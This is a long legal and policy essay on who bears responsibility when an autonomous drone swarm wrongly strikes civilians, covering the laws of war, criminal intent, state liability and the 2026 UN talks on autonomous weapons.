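It is harder for the commander to show that he directed the attack at a specific objective. He knew of no particular vehicle when he sent the drones to find armoured vehicles in 16 square kilometres. In his defence, one can argue that each drone attacks one object it has classified, which is more specific than shelling a field. The strength of that argument depends on how well the software classifies objects. According to *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022), lawyers dispute whether accuracy in identifying targets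 is a suitable test of the rule of distinction, and a mistaken identification doesn't automatically break that rule.

Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that states have not agreed how accurate a weapon must be. She adds that a weapon has to recognise what it must not attack as well as what it may. The rule that let any one of three drones trigger an attack led the swarm to attack more than a quarter of the tractors it examined, so its use over farmland would be very hard to defend. An error rate of 2.6 per cent would be much easier to defend.

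Article 51(5) also treats an attack as indiscriminate if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. At that rate, the commander in the earlier example could expect about one wrong attack every two missions. Lawyers could argue over whether a mistaken attack counts, because the rule is mainly about bystanders near a real target. But a commander can hardly call a death unexpected if he predicted it from his own figures. If nobody can estimate how often the swarm errs after heavy losses, he has no figure for expected harm to weigh against the military advantage.

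### Whether anyone can still cancel the attack

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. Once an attack is under way, it "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

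The sentence does not specify who must do this. Bo reports that lawyers apply it to the people who carry out an attack, possibly including an autonomous weapon's operator, though she notes the possible objection that monitoring an attack is different from carrying it out.

A supervisor who can't stop the swarm hasn't necessarily breached the duty. Gunners can't recall a shell either, and nobody thinks that this makes artillery unlawful. But the comparison is weak, because a shell is in the air for a minute or so, while the swarm searches for half an hour, long enough for farmers to arrive after the launch. Another argument is that if no one sees the tractor, it hasn't "become apparent" to anyone that the target is civilian. On that reading, though, an army could avoid the duty by seeing less, which fits badly with the "constant care" for civilians that Article 57 also requires.

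The army's clearest failure may come before launch. If it could have used drones that lock their weapons when they lose the link, but chose drones that continue without it, it may have broken the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing its weapons. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military needs. A commander who expects jamming could argue that drones that lock would achieve nothing. That argument is reasonable if the drones will fly over trenches that civilians left long ago, but weak if they will fly over fields that people still farm. Bo finds a degree of consensus among some states and experts that the law requires supervision and the ability to intervene when the surroundings are changing and unpredictable.

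The commander's duties also depend on what counts as one attack. If the whole mission is a single attack, the duty to suspend it lasts 30 minutes, and nobody can perform that duty if the swarm is out of contact. If each strike is a separate attack, someone should be deciding on each one and verifying its target, but nobody is doing so. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the law assumes a discrete decision behind every attack, whereas a swarm's choices arise from many drones and sensors together. One counterargument is that the commander made a single decision covering every strike, as he would for a barrage. But then his checks before launch have to cover everything the drones might hit.

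The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It sets no numerical threshold for doubt, so an engineer has to choose one. If the drones may attack at 60 per cent confidence, and that figure is accurate, two in five of the targets they attack at that level are misidentified.

### Where a reviewer would find the human decision

Under Article 36, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The article does not require the state to publish the result or let an outsider check it. A useful review would cover the swarm after losses as well as at full strength. The state would also have to decide which software changes call for another review.

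Burak Oktenli argues in his article for the Lieber Institute that reviewers should also examine the composition rule. They should be able to identify, before the swarm flies, where a human judgment enters in each mode of operation. He describes three rules that he sees at work in Ukraine:

| Composition rule | Where the human decision is | Difficulty for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Every drone's own targeting threshold must be met | In the confirmations people give for each drone | Few, if people recorded the confirmations |
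| Enough members must succeed | In the plan for the whole group | One drone's conduct doesn't show whether the operation was lawful |
| One drone leads and the rest follow | In the settings someone gave the leader | That person may not have understood what the followers would do |

Oktenli associates the first rule with small Ukrainian drone teams early in the war. Responsibility was easy to trace in those teams because people confirmed the attacks. Confidence thresholds alone would not have made it easy to trace. If three drones must each identify a target with 90 per cent confidence before the swarm attacks, they can all do so without anyone looking at the target. The last human decision about identification was then to set the threshold at 90 per cent, which an engineer may have done two years earlier.

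The rule that enough members must succeed can also make two decisions look like one. An army may plan a raid to succeed if ten of 40 drones get through, but that plan doesn't determine how each of the ten chooses its target. The planners have still accepted that the survivors will fly with few neighbours, which makes wrong attacks more likely under the majority rule.

A swarm with a leader is the easiest to supervise, because one person can check one drone's target far more easily than 40 drones' targets. But if the enemy shoots down the leader and another drone takes its place, someone must already have decided whether the old approval still counts. A reviewer could ask about this in advance, and about what happens when the link fails. In the invented case, a reviewer would have found that people chose the 40 drones' settings and decided to launch them, but chose none of the individual targets.

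A 2022 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on retaining human responsibility describes four wider difficulties. In Oktenli's summary, the law is unsettled on how its rules apply to autonomous weapons, unpredictable software worsens old disputes about responsibility, many people share the work, and a commander who commits to using the system can't easily foresee what it will do. Oktenli regards only the last as partly an engineering problem. That seems too strict, because more predictable software would also reduce the disputes that unpredictability causes. Better engineering would not settle the law, though, or determine which of a dozen people should have asked about losses.

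### What a log can prove

An investigator would want the swarm's records. According to Oktenli, a good log can show which features of an object led the software to classify it as it did, and whether the classification switched back and forth before settling. If the software's classification of the tractor changed four times in three seconds before the drone struck it, the army would have to explain why it let the drone attack without human approval.

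Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that anyone who alters an entry leaves a trace. The entries can still be wrong if the drone recorded false data. If an enemy has shifted the drones' apparent position by 800 metres, for example, the log may place a strike 300 metres inside the square when the crater is 500 metres outside it. No one has altered the log, and the drones' records may all agree because the same false signal reached every drone.

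Oktenli is especially concerned about an enemy who distorts a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks, so gradually that no single reading would look wrong. He therefore wants armies to protect and document the data going into the system as well as the log of what the system did with it. Craters, satellite pictures, wreckage and the accounts of people in the village could help investigators expose such a deception.

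A drone that explodes destroys its log. It could first send copies to neighbouring drones, but not while the enemy is jamming their radios. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that after a jammed mission nobody can verify what the drones saw or targeted. That goes too far if some drones return or fail to explode, since their memories may still hold the pictures.

### Intent, knowledge and taking a risk

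Prosecutors need evidence of what a person was thinking as well as what the drones did. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A supervisor who only suspects that a drone is attacking a tractor is unlikely to meet that standard.

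Additional Protocol I has its own list of serious violations, which states must punish in their own courts. For unlawful attacks it requires the person to have acted "wilfully", which lawyers have interpreted more broadly:

| What the supervisor thinks | "Wilfully" under the Protocol | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the farmer dead | Yes | Yes |
| She is virtually certain the drone will kill him | Yes | Yes |
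| She sees that it may kill him and accepts that (*dolus eventualis*) | Yes | Disputed |
| She sees the risk and carries on regardless (recklessness) | Yes | No |
| She should have seen the risk but didn't (negligence) | No | No |

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) interprets the court's judgment on Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as ruling out both recklessness and dolus eventualis. Bo agrees about recklessness but reports that lawyers still disagree about dolus eventualis.

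Bo has argued for counting some kinds of risk-taking as intent. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021) summarises her argument that this would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts the risk that an AI-assisted attack will kill civilians. But she thinks that even this lower standard would often fail, because working with such software changes what people perceive. If the screen marks a farmer's tractor with the same red symbol as a tank, the supervisor doesn't know about the risk to the farmer and so hasn't accepted it. A lower standard would therefore make it easier to hold responsible a commander who ignored a warning than a supervisor who was misled by the display.

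There is also a reasonable case against lowering the standard of intent to recklessness. Commanders in ordinary warfare often know that an attack may kill civilians, and the law permits some of those attacks. A crime of recklessness would have to distinguish unjustified risks from lawful ones, or it could make every gunner who fired near a village a criminal.

Statistical likelihood doesn't satisfy the requirement of intent. A general who approves 200 missions that each carry a 2 per cent chance of killing a farmer can be nearly certain that someone will die, though he doesn't expect a death in any particular mission. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes, international criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, so the general's near-certainty about the whole campaign would be a weak basis for convicting him over a single death.

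Bo also finds a problem with how the crime is defined. Neither treaty contains a war crime that matches the basic ban on indiscriminate attacks. International judges have filled the gap by treating such attacks as attacks directed at civilians, including in the cases of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić and the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda. The fit is imperfect because a person who attacks indiscriminately usually risks harming civilians without aiming at them.

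The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that a responsibility gap already exists with human soldiers. When a soldier honestly mistakes a tractor for a tank, nobody has committed a war crime. In his view, the gap with machines matters only if it is larger. Bo accepts that the existing gap is real but not that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can compare the two cleanly, because errors in modern targeting come from people and software together. For example, a supervisor may approve a wrong target because of what the display shows, which reflects training data that other people labelled.

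Heller's point is a good answer to critics who treat every mistaken strike as an unsolved crime. It is less convincing when an army has built a fault into hundreds of drones. A soldier's misjudgment usually ends with one strike, whereas a bad composition rule can keep causing the same mistake until someone changes it.

### Failing to stop an attack

The supervisor in the invented case did not launch the attack, so her possible offence is failing to send the abort command. The treaties, however, mostly describe unlawful attacks as acts rather than omissions. Failing to verify a target or suspend an attack breaches Article 57, but Bo notes that neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute makes such a failure a crime in itself.

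Most national legal systems nevertheless allow a conviction for committing a crime by omission if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. The Protocol also obliges states to repress serious violations that result from a failure to act. The Rome Statute is less clear, because its drafters deleted a general provision on omissions and scholars disagree about the effect of the deletion. Omission liability also fits more easily where the crime consists of causing a result. The Protocol's crimes require a death or serious injury, while the Statute's concern the act of directing or launching an attack.

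The person must also have been able to prevent the result. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023), which summarises another article by Bo, compares the supervisor with someone who could easily save a drowning person and chooses not to. The comparison fails if the abort command can't arrive in time. Bo's theory therefore depends on the control that the critics say is missing, and she wants a new treaty to require that control.

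The less power an army gives its supervisor to stop the drones, the harder it becomes to convict her for not stopping them. That is fair to her, but limiting her power also removes a safeguard for the farmer and shields one of the few people a court might have held to account.

### Commanders, forces and machines

Prosecutors might prefer command responsibility because its mental standard is lower and doesn't require intent. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps.

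The article works well when a commander ignores reports that his soldiers are shooting prisoners. The soldiers have committed crimes, and he could have stopped them or handed them to investigators. Drones have no intent, so they cannot commit a crime for which the commander would be liable under the article. He also cannot refer a drone for prosecution. Calling the swarm his "forces" would stretch a word that clearly means people in this context.

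Article 28 can still apply to the people who run the swarm. Suppose the supervisor recognises the farmer and deliberately lets the drone continue. If a court treats her omission as a war crime, and the commander had reason to know that she did such things, he could be liable for failing to control her. If she made an honest mistake, she committed no crime for which he could be liable, even if he trained her badly.

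Some lawyers would extend the doctrine to machines, since a commander can limit, recall or stop using a weapon. This would match how armies control swarms. But legislators would have to create a new offence of negligent supervision of a weapon and decide how much care it requires. Judges could not fairly create that offence during one commander's trial.

### Making the state pay

A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. The usual test is whether the conduct counts as the state's own and breached one of its obligations. Soldiers' conduct does count as the state's, and the Rome Statute does not affect state responsibility. If the army failed to take feasible precautions, the state is responsible even if each officer can truthfully say that someone else had the missing information.

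Defenders of existing law can fairly say that state responsibility closes much of the gap. A state can pay the farmer's family, change the composition rule and withdraw the drones, while a convicted supervisor could do none of these. But the state is responsible only if it broke a rule. If the army took every feasible precaution and the swarm still killed the farmer, the attack may have been lawful, and his family may have no claim.

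Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, has proposed a regime of "war torts". A tort is a wrong, such as negligent driving, for which the remedy is compensation. In 2016 she argued that autonomous weapons might do things that look like war crimes without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be held accountable for serious violations of this kind. In 2022 she proposed that states should pay for civilian harm in war even when the act that caused it was lawful. A state that gains from using a dangerous weapon would then pay for more of the harm it causes, much as a factory owner may have to pay for an explosion that nobody could have prevented.

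The main objection to compensation is that it condemns and deters a killing less strongly than a trial would. After the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay the families of the 248 Iranian victims $61.8 million, about $250,000 each victim, without admitting legal liability. No court tried any of the crew. A government can treat such payments as an ordinary cost of war, and the money comes from taxpayers, who did not choose the target.

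However, the threat of prison can't deter someone who didn't know of the danger, and most of the people in the tractor case knew only part of it. The state is better placed to combine what they knew, so making it pay may do more to prevent a fault in the composition rule. But if a commander was warned and launched anyway, payment by the state is a poor substitute for a trial. Crootof meant her proposal to complement criminal law, so the state could be made to pay and the commander could still be tried.

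### Swarms for hire

A private military company, rather than the army, may be operating the swarm. Such companies now combine drones, electronic warfare and data services into packages that clients can use immediately, according to RUSI's *From Drones to Data*. Štandekar (2026), in *PMSCs meet AI-driven swarm drones*, examines states' reliance on these companies and calls the accountability problems "paradigm-shifting".

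Hiring a company can make state responsibility harder to prove. If the company's staff are formally part of the armed forces, or follow the army's instructions to search a particular square, their conduct is usually attributed to the state. But if a ministry hires a company to protect a border, and the company chooses the areas, the target types and what the drones do when they have no link, the ministry can claim that it never directed the operation that killed the farmer. The ministry would still have its own duties, including a duty to ensure respect for the laws of war, but the family would have to prove a breach of one of those duties instead.

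Command responsibility also depends on whether a company manager effectively acts as a military commander. If he does, he can be held responsible for subordinates' crimes that he "should have known" about. Under the Rome Statute, other superiors are responsible only if they knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated", that their subordinates were committing crimes. A manager in a distant office may be able to argue in his defence that he never received the reports.

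The company may also regard its software as a trade secret. Partly for this reason, Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants the makers of these systems to be liable. A government could solve some of the problem with a contract that requires the company to disclose the composition rule before the weapons review and hand over the logs after a strike.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Castellanos-Jankiewicz tests the law against an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts found terrain images and target-recognition code on the drone's unencrypted computer. The drone had no antenna for contacting an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account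 of the same investigation, notes that a missing antenna alone would not prove autonomous targeting, since a drone can fly a fixed route. The code is better evidence, but all the technical findings about the fatal drone come from the Ukrainian side. About six drones flew together without transmitting, but nobody has shown that they coordinated.

According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", so it is unclear who intended the deaths. But other accounts describe a more specific human decision. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was meant to choose the final target, apparently a propane tank. The drone then failed to get round a building and exploded.

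A prosecutor could ask why the operators chose that station without first settling how autonomous the drone was. If the station supplied the army, it might have been a lawful target, and the prosecutor would then compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage. If the operators knew it served only civilians, sending the drone there could be a war crime, however the drone picked its tank. A prosecutor would have less evidence in the invented case of the 40 drones, because their commander chose no particular object.

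### The attack on the tractors, person by person

If the supervisor had three seconds and no link, she almost certainly committed no crime, because she could not have cancelled the attack and nothing suggests that she wanted the farmer dead. If she had a minute, a working link and a warning that the drone had lost its neighbours, she may have breached her duty to suspend the attack. But the warning indicated only a higher risk of error, so under the Rome Statute she would probably not be convicted unless she had looked at the picture and recognised the tractor. Her own army could still discipline her for neglect of duty, since military law in many countries punishes carelessness that is not a war crime.

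The commander has a weaker defence on the duty to take precautions. If he knew that nobody had tested the swarm after heavy losses, and sent it over farmland within range of enemy guns, he probably failed to do everything feasible to protect civilians. That failure isn't a war crime in itself. Knowing of a 2 per cent risk is very different from knowing that a death will occur, so a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would struggle to make a case. A national court that accepts recklessness as grounds for guilt could convict him if he had no good reason to take the risk.

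The engineers are harder to prosecute. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime by providing the means must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and engineers who sell a badly tested swarm don't want it to kill farmers. There may also have been no crime for them to assist. If they hid from the army how losses affect the swarm, national laws on fraud or dangerous products may be a better way to hold them responsible than the laws of war.

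An official who approved the swarm without asking about losses probably has not committed an international crime either. The duty to review weapons belongs to the state, so a careless review is evidence against the state.

That leaves the state with the weakest defence. The swarm belonged to its army, and it would have been simple to bar drones without neighbours from attacking. The state's lawyers could reply that nobody had noticed the problem and that the law does not require perfect foresight. To answer them, the family would need the test reports and the composition rule, which the army holds. Under Crootof's later proposal, the family would have to show only that the army's drones killed him, not that the army should have known about the problem.

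## What governments and the Red Cross want humans to control

The farmer's family would have a stronger case if states had agreed beforehand on what people must control when they use such a swarm. States have discussed this in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

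Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts' talks from 2024 to 2026, asked delegates whether a person always has to control or oversee a weapon while it selects and attacks targets. Alternatively, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, people might exercise their control earlier, before the weapon starts choosing. The main proposals require a human decision at one or more of these points:

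- Each attack: a person approves every target.
- Operation: a person watches the swarm and can stop it.
- Launch: a person sends the swarm out within operating limits and need not do anything more.

Few governments want a permanent rule that a human must approve every attack. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, but most of the debate in Geneva is about how much control humans must keep once they no longer approve each target.

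### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Written US policy focuses on the period before launch. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Both "appropriate" and "judgment" are broad terms. The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level of judgment can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. Judgment means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, with proper care and in line with the laws of war, and doesn't require operating it by hand. A commander who studies a map of the square, sets the half-hour limit and orders the launch has exercised judgment in this sense. The directive recognises weapons with a person in the loop and weapons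 with a person on the loop, but requires neither.

It does require testing and approval. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. If machine learning changes how it operates, testers must examine it again. Some weapons also need a senior review, in which three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive this review in an urgent military need, but Congress must now be notified of any waiver.

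These demands address the critics' first premise more directly than a supervisor does, because they require someone to find out, before a swarm flies, how it behaves under attack. But they are vague about which test results are acceptable. The directive requires engineers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures but sets no maximum failure rate. If a test report predicted one wrong attack in every two missions, one group of officials could approve the swarm and another could refuse it, and both would have followed the directive.

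### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the American military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg News saw the document, and NDTV carried its report. According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates actions. A new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of rivals may require completely autonomous systems.

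Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official's statement and the chapter's can both be true, since the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. However, "critical operational decisions" could mean the decision to launch a swarm rather than the decision to strike a particular vehicle. The claim about selecting targets is true only if the Pentagon doesn't count the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis as AI.

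The doctrine is clearer about who is responsible. Whatever tools they use, commanders are responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, and for following the law of war. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says that AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, so the update was due by the end of September. As of early December, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued it, and the 2023 directive remained the latest known version. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a directive of 30 November that set deadlines for a new headquarters to bring the military's drone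 efforts together by October 2027. The article mentions no new rule on human judgment. The Pentagon may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

At least one Pentagon supplier wants a stricter rule. Anthropic, an American AI company whose software runs on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the Pentagon by insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

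### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and restricts the rest. The ICRC doesn't ask for a person to approve every attack. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) sets out its proposals in detail.

The ICRC defended a paragraph in the experts' draft of July 2026 that prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Because this wording concerns effects, it would forbid a swarm whose users can't estimate how many tractors it will hit, but not one whose users merely can't predict which drone will fly where. The ICRC connects the paragraph to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

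The ban on targeting people would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not risk breaking the law. Wounded or surrendering soldiers are no longer lawful targets, but they look much like soldiers who are still fighting. Using a weapon that attacked them all could violate the rule against ordering that there be no survivors. The organisation also fears that criminals and armed groups would get hold of such weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

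This ban would probably cover the ten quadcopters that reportedly attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut if their software was searching for soldiers. It might not cover them if the software was searching only for vehicles, even though people died. It wouldn't cover the 40 drones in the invented case because they are searching for armoured vehicles, although every armoured vehicle has a crew.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to allow only targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A tank is very unlikely to become a civilian vehicle during a mission, but other objects can change status. An army may use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning, which makes the bus a lawful target, and return it to the bus company by the afternoon. A drone that still has the bus on its target list would then attack civilians.

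That restriction is sensible, but it wouldn't have saved the farmer. His tractor's status never changed; the drones were searching for something that was military by nature and mistook the tractor for it. Preventing that error depends on the ICRC's other demands, which include testing in realistic and variable conditions and keeping the identification, selection and attack functions "adequately predictable and reliable". Since 2021 the ICRC has also recommended keeping autonomous weapons away from places where there are civilians and requiring effective supervision with a way to intervene in time, so it treats the supervisor as one of several safeguards.

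### From the December draft to the September text

The experts negotiated over a document that they called the rolling text. A version from November 2024 would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the wording had become softer. The draft of that month, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said that such judgement and control "is needed" for lawful use and listed what states "should" do to ensure it:

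- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that the users can adequately anticipate and control the effects;
- stop the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself;
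- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Because of the "and/or", a swarm whose weapons lock after 30 minutes could meet that point without anyone watching it. Even this draft therefore did not strictly require a person on the loop.

The experts adopted their final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. When in den Bosch presented it a week later, he told delegates that it required control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and that it specified how people exercise them. Neither he nor Türkiye's delegate used the words "context-appropriate" to describe the requirement. The transcript of his presentation, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also mentions measures for various stages of a weapon's life and measures on responsibility and accountability.

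Much of the list probably survived in some form. On the day before the adoption, in den Bosch said that one of the paragraphs on human control essentially followed the experts' 2023 report, under which states should limit, where necessary, target types, duration, area and scale. On the last day, Türkiye's delegate still referred to a paragraph about mission parameters. But the delegate also stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A country that accepts the text on that understanding can fly a swarm without direct human control for part of its mission.

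The text describes an autonomous weapon by what it is capable of doing, not by what it was designed for, and makes an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, In den Bosch explained that this means a group that people have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A system counts as an autonomous weapon if people give it only a class of targets and it finds the individual objects by itself. The commander who sends 40 drones to find armoured vehicles has named only a class, so the text covers his swarm. A supervisor with an abort command doesn't change that, because the drones are capable of attacking without her.

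### The argument over "predictable"

Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the December 2025 draft dropped the wording on predictability, and that participants in an online consultation the next month asked for it back. In den Bosch restored it, and the July 2026 draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

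The delegates then argued about what "predictability" and "reliability" meant. In one sitting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine called requiring them "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user would want a weapon to have both. Ukraine's view carries some weight because it uses small swarms in combat. Mexico and Peru also wanted to keep the words. Australia and Singapore wanted to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of them, and Singapore mentioned that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard they implied. Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning.

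On 3 September, Robert in den Bosch tried to save the paragraph by explaining in the text what each concept required. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version contains none of the four words and no references to ethics or to design and development. It blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening provisions that had wide support.

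The British objection was fair, because "predictable" alone doesn't specify what someone should predict or how accurately. Removing the word may therefore make little difference if the text still prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. It probably does, because in den Bosch announced no change to that paragraph when he presented the revised draft.

Losing the word "traceable" is more serious. Britain explained that engineers use it to mean that someone can reconstruct which data and steps led a system to its output. An investigator needs to do this to find out whether the drone that struck the tractor had lost its neighbours. Removing references to design also matters more for swarms than for most weapons, because engineers fix the composition rule during design.

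Another important change concerns understanding. Earlier drafts told states to ensure that people understood the weapon's limits and expected effects. In den Bosch thought that nobody could easily guarantee understanding, so the revised draft asked states to ensure, in the words of the United Nations transcript of 3 September, that "it can be understood". In the invented case, an engineer who asked about losses could have understood their effect on the swarm, but the commander and the supervisor did not. The December draft recommended instructing commanders and operators, so an army that followed it would have told them about this effect. Under the later wording, an army might comply just by having the information on file.

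### Two more years

The treaty's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting formal negotiations on a binding treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The conference agreed on a compromise under which the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, together with other possible measures. In 2028 they will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

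Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters in Geneva that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. According to A News, the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity and urged states to act on an October resolution of a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

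That number overstates the support for immediate talks in Geneva. Voting in a committee, where a majority is enough, commits a government to less than negotiating does. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban, counted just over 95 countries in favour of a treaty, according to A News. Under the consensus rule, the count matters less than whether any member objects. The campaign has therefore suggested the General Assembly as another place to negotiate. States could adopt a treaty there despite objections, but the objecting countries, which include some of the main users of military drones, would not have to join it.

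Supporters want a treaty mainly because they doubt that every army will interpret existing law the same way. Austria warned the other members in September of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and said that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. The rules on precautions make differing interpretations plausible, since two armies can both promise to do everything feasible while one programs its drones to lock when they lose the link and the other lets them continue.

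Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It considers existing law fully applicable and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in some ways. It accepts that people must control these weapons, but wants each state to choose the "specific forms and methods of such control". Türkiye's delegate said that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. These governments already accept the duty to spare farmers, so they can fairly say that a treaty would not create it. But under their position, the farmer's family has no way to show that a particular form of control was inadequate if the army that used the swarm also decides what counts as control.

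The large military powers did not all take the same side. Britain wanted a new mandate that would preserve the September consensus, and China supported further rules under the convention if members agreed on them by consensus.

### Why David Omand changed his mind

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, now defends human supervision, which he used to doubt. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission on armed drones, which doubted that autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from fighters or weigh harm to civilians against military advantage. He told The Guardian in 2026 that he had changed his mind, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg.

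His main reason is speed. Drones and hypersonic missiles leave people no time to approve each action, so he thinks the move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" is inevitable. The person on the loop would still set the mission's parameters and oversee the weapon, and he believes this would keep moral control with that person. He also thinks that relying on human decisions when seconds count is likely to kill more bystanders.

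His other reason is that AI has improved. He believes that a machine can now attack lawful targets, including people, in a way that reflects sound moral reasoning, provided that humans design the framework and still oversee it. He would break the drone's decision into six variables. Before each mission, an operator would weight each one and enter information about the location, such as the expected percentage of civilians around the target.

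Such a setting could substantially reduce the share of wrong targets. Suppose a drone recognises 80 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 10 per cent of tractors for them. In a square with 90 armoured vehicles and ten tractors, it would pick out 72 armoured vehicles and one tractor, so about 1 per cent of its targets would be wrong. In a square with ten armoured vehicles and 90 tractors, the same drone would pick out eight armoured vehicles and nine tractors, so more than half of its targets would be wrong. An operator who entered the second mixture could make the swarm require three drones to agree, which would reduce the share of tractors among its targets to about 2 per cent if the drones made their mistakes independently.

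However, if the operator chooses the setting expecting ten tractors and 90 turn up for the harvest, the swarm will attack far too readily. Giving a high weight to civilian lives doesn't help either if the software has classified a tractor as an armoured vehicle, because the calculation then includes no civilian. Omand's proposal therefore does more to establish who decided how much risk to accept than to prevent misclassification.

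Chris Cole, who directs the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called Omand's position ridiculous and dangerous. He says that AI only processes data and can't distinguish civilians from fighters or judge whether a death is proportionate to a military gain. His point about proportionality is strong, but his point about distinguishing is too sweeping for vehicles. Software can often tell a tank from a tractor, and the dispute is over how often it fails. Omand has worked for defence companies and advises an investment firm that backs cybersecurity businesses, though that doesn't weaken his arguments.

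British policy already allows something close to what he describes. It requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepts that people can exercise control by setting a system's operating parameters. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, went further, saying Britain must be able to take the human out of the loop when necessary.

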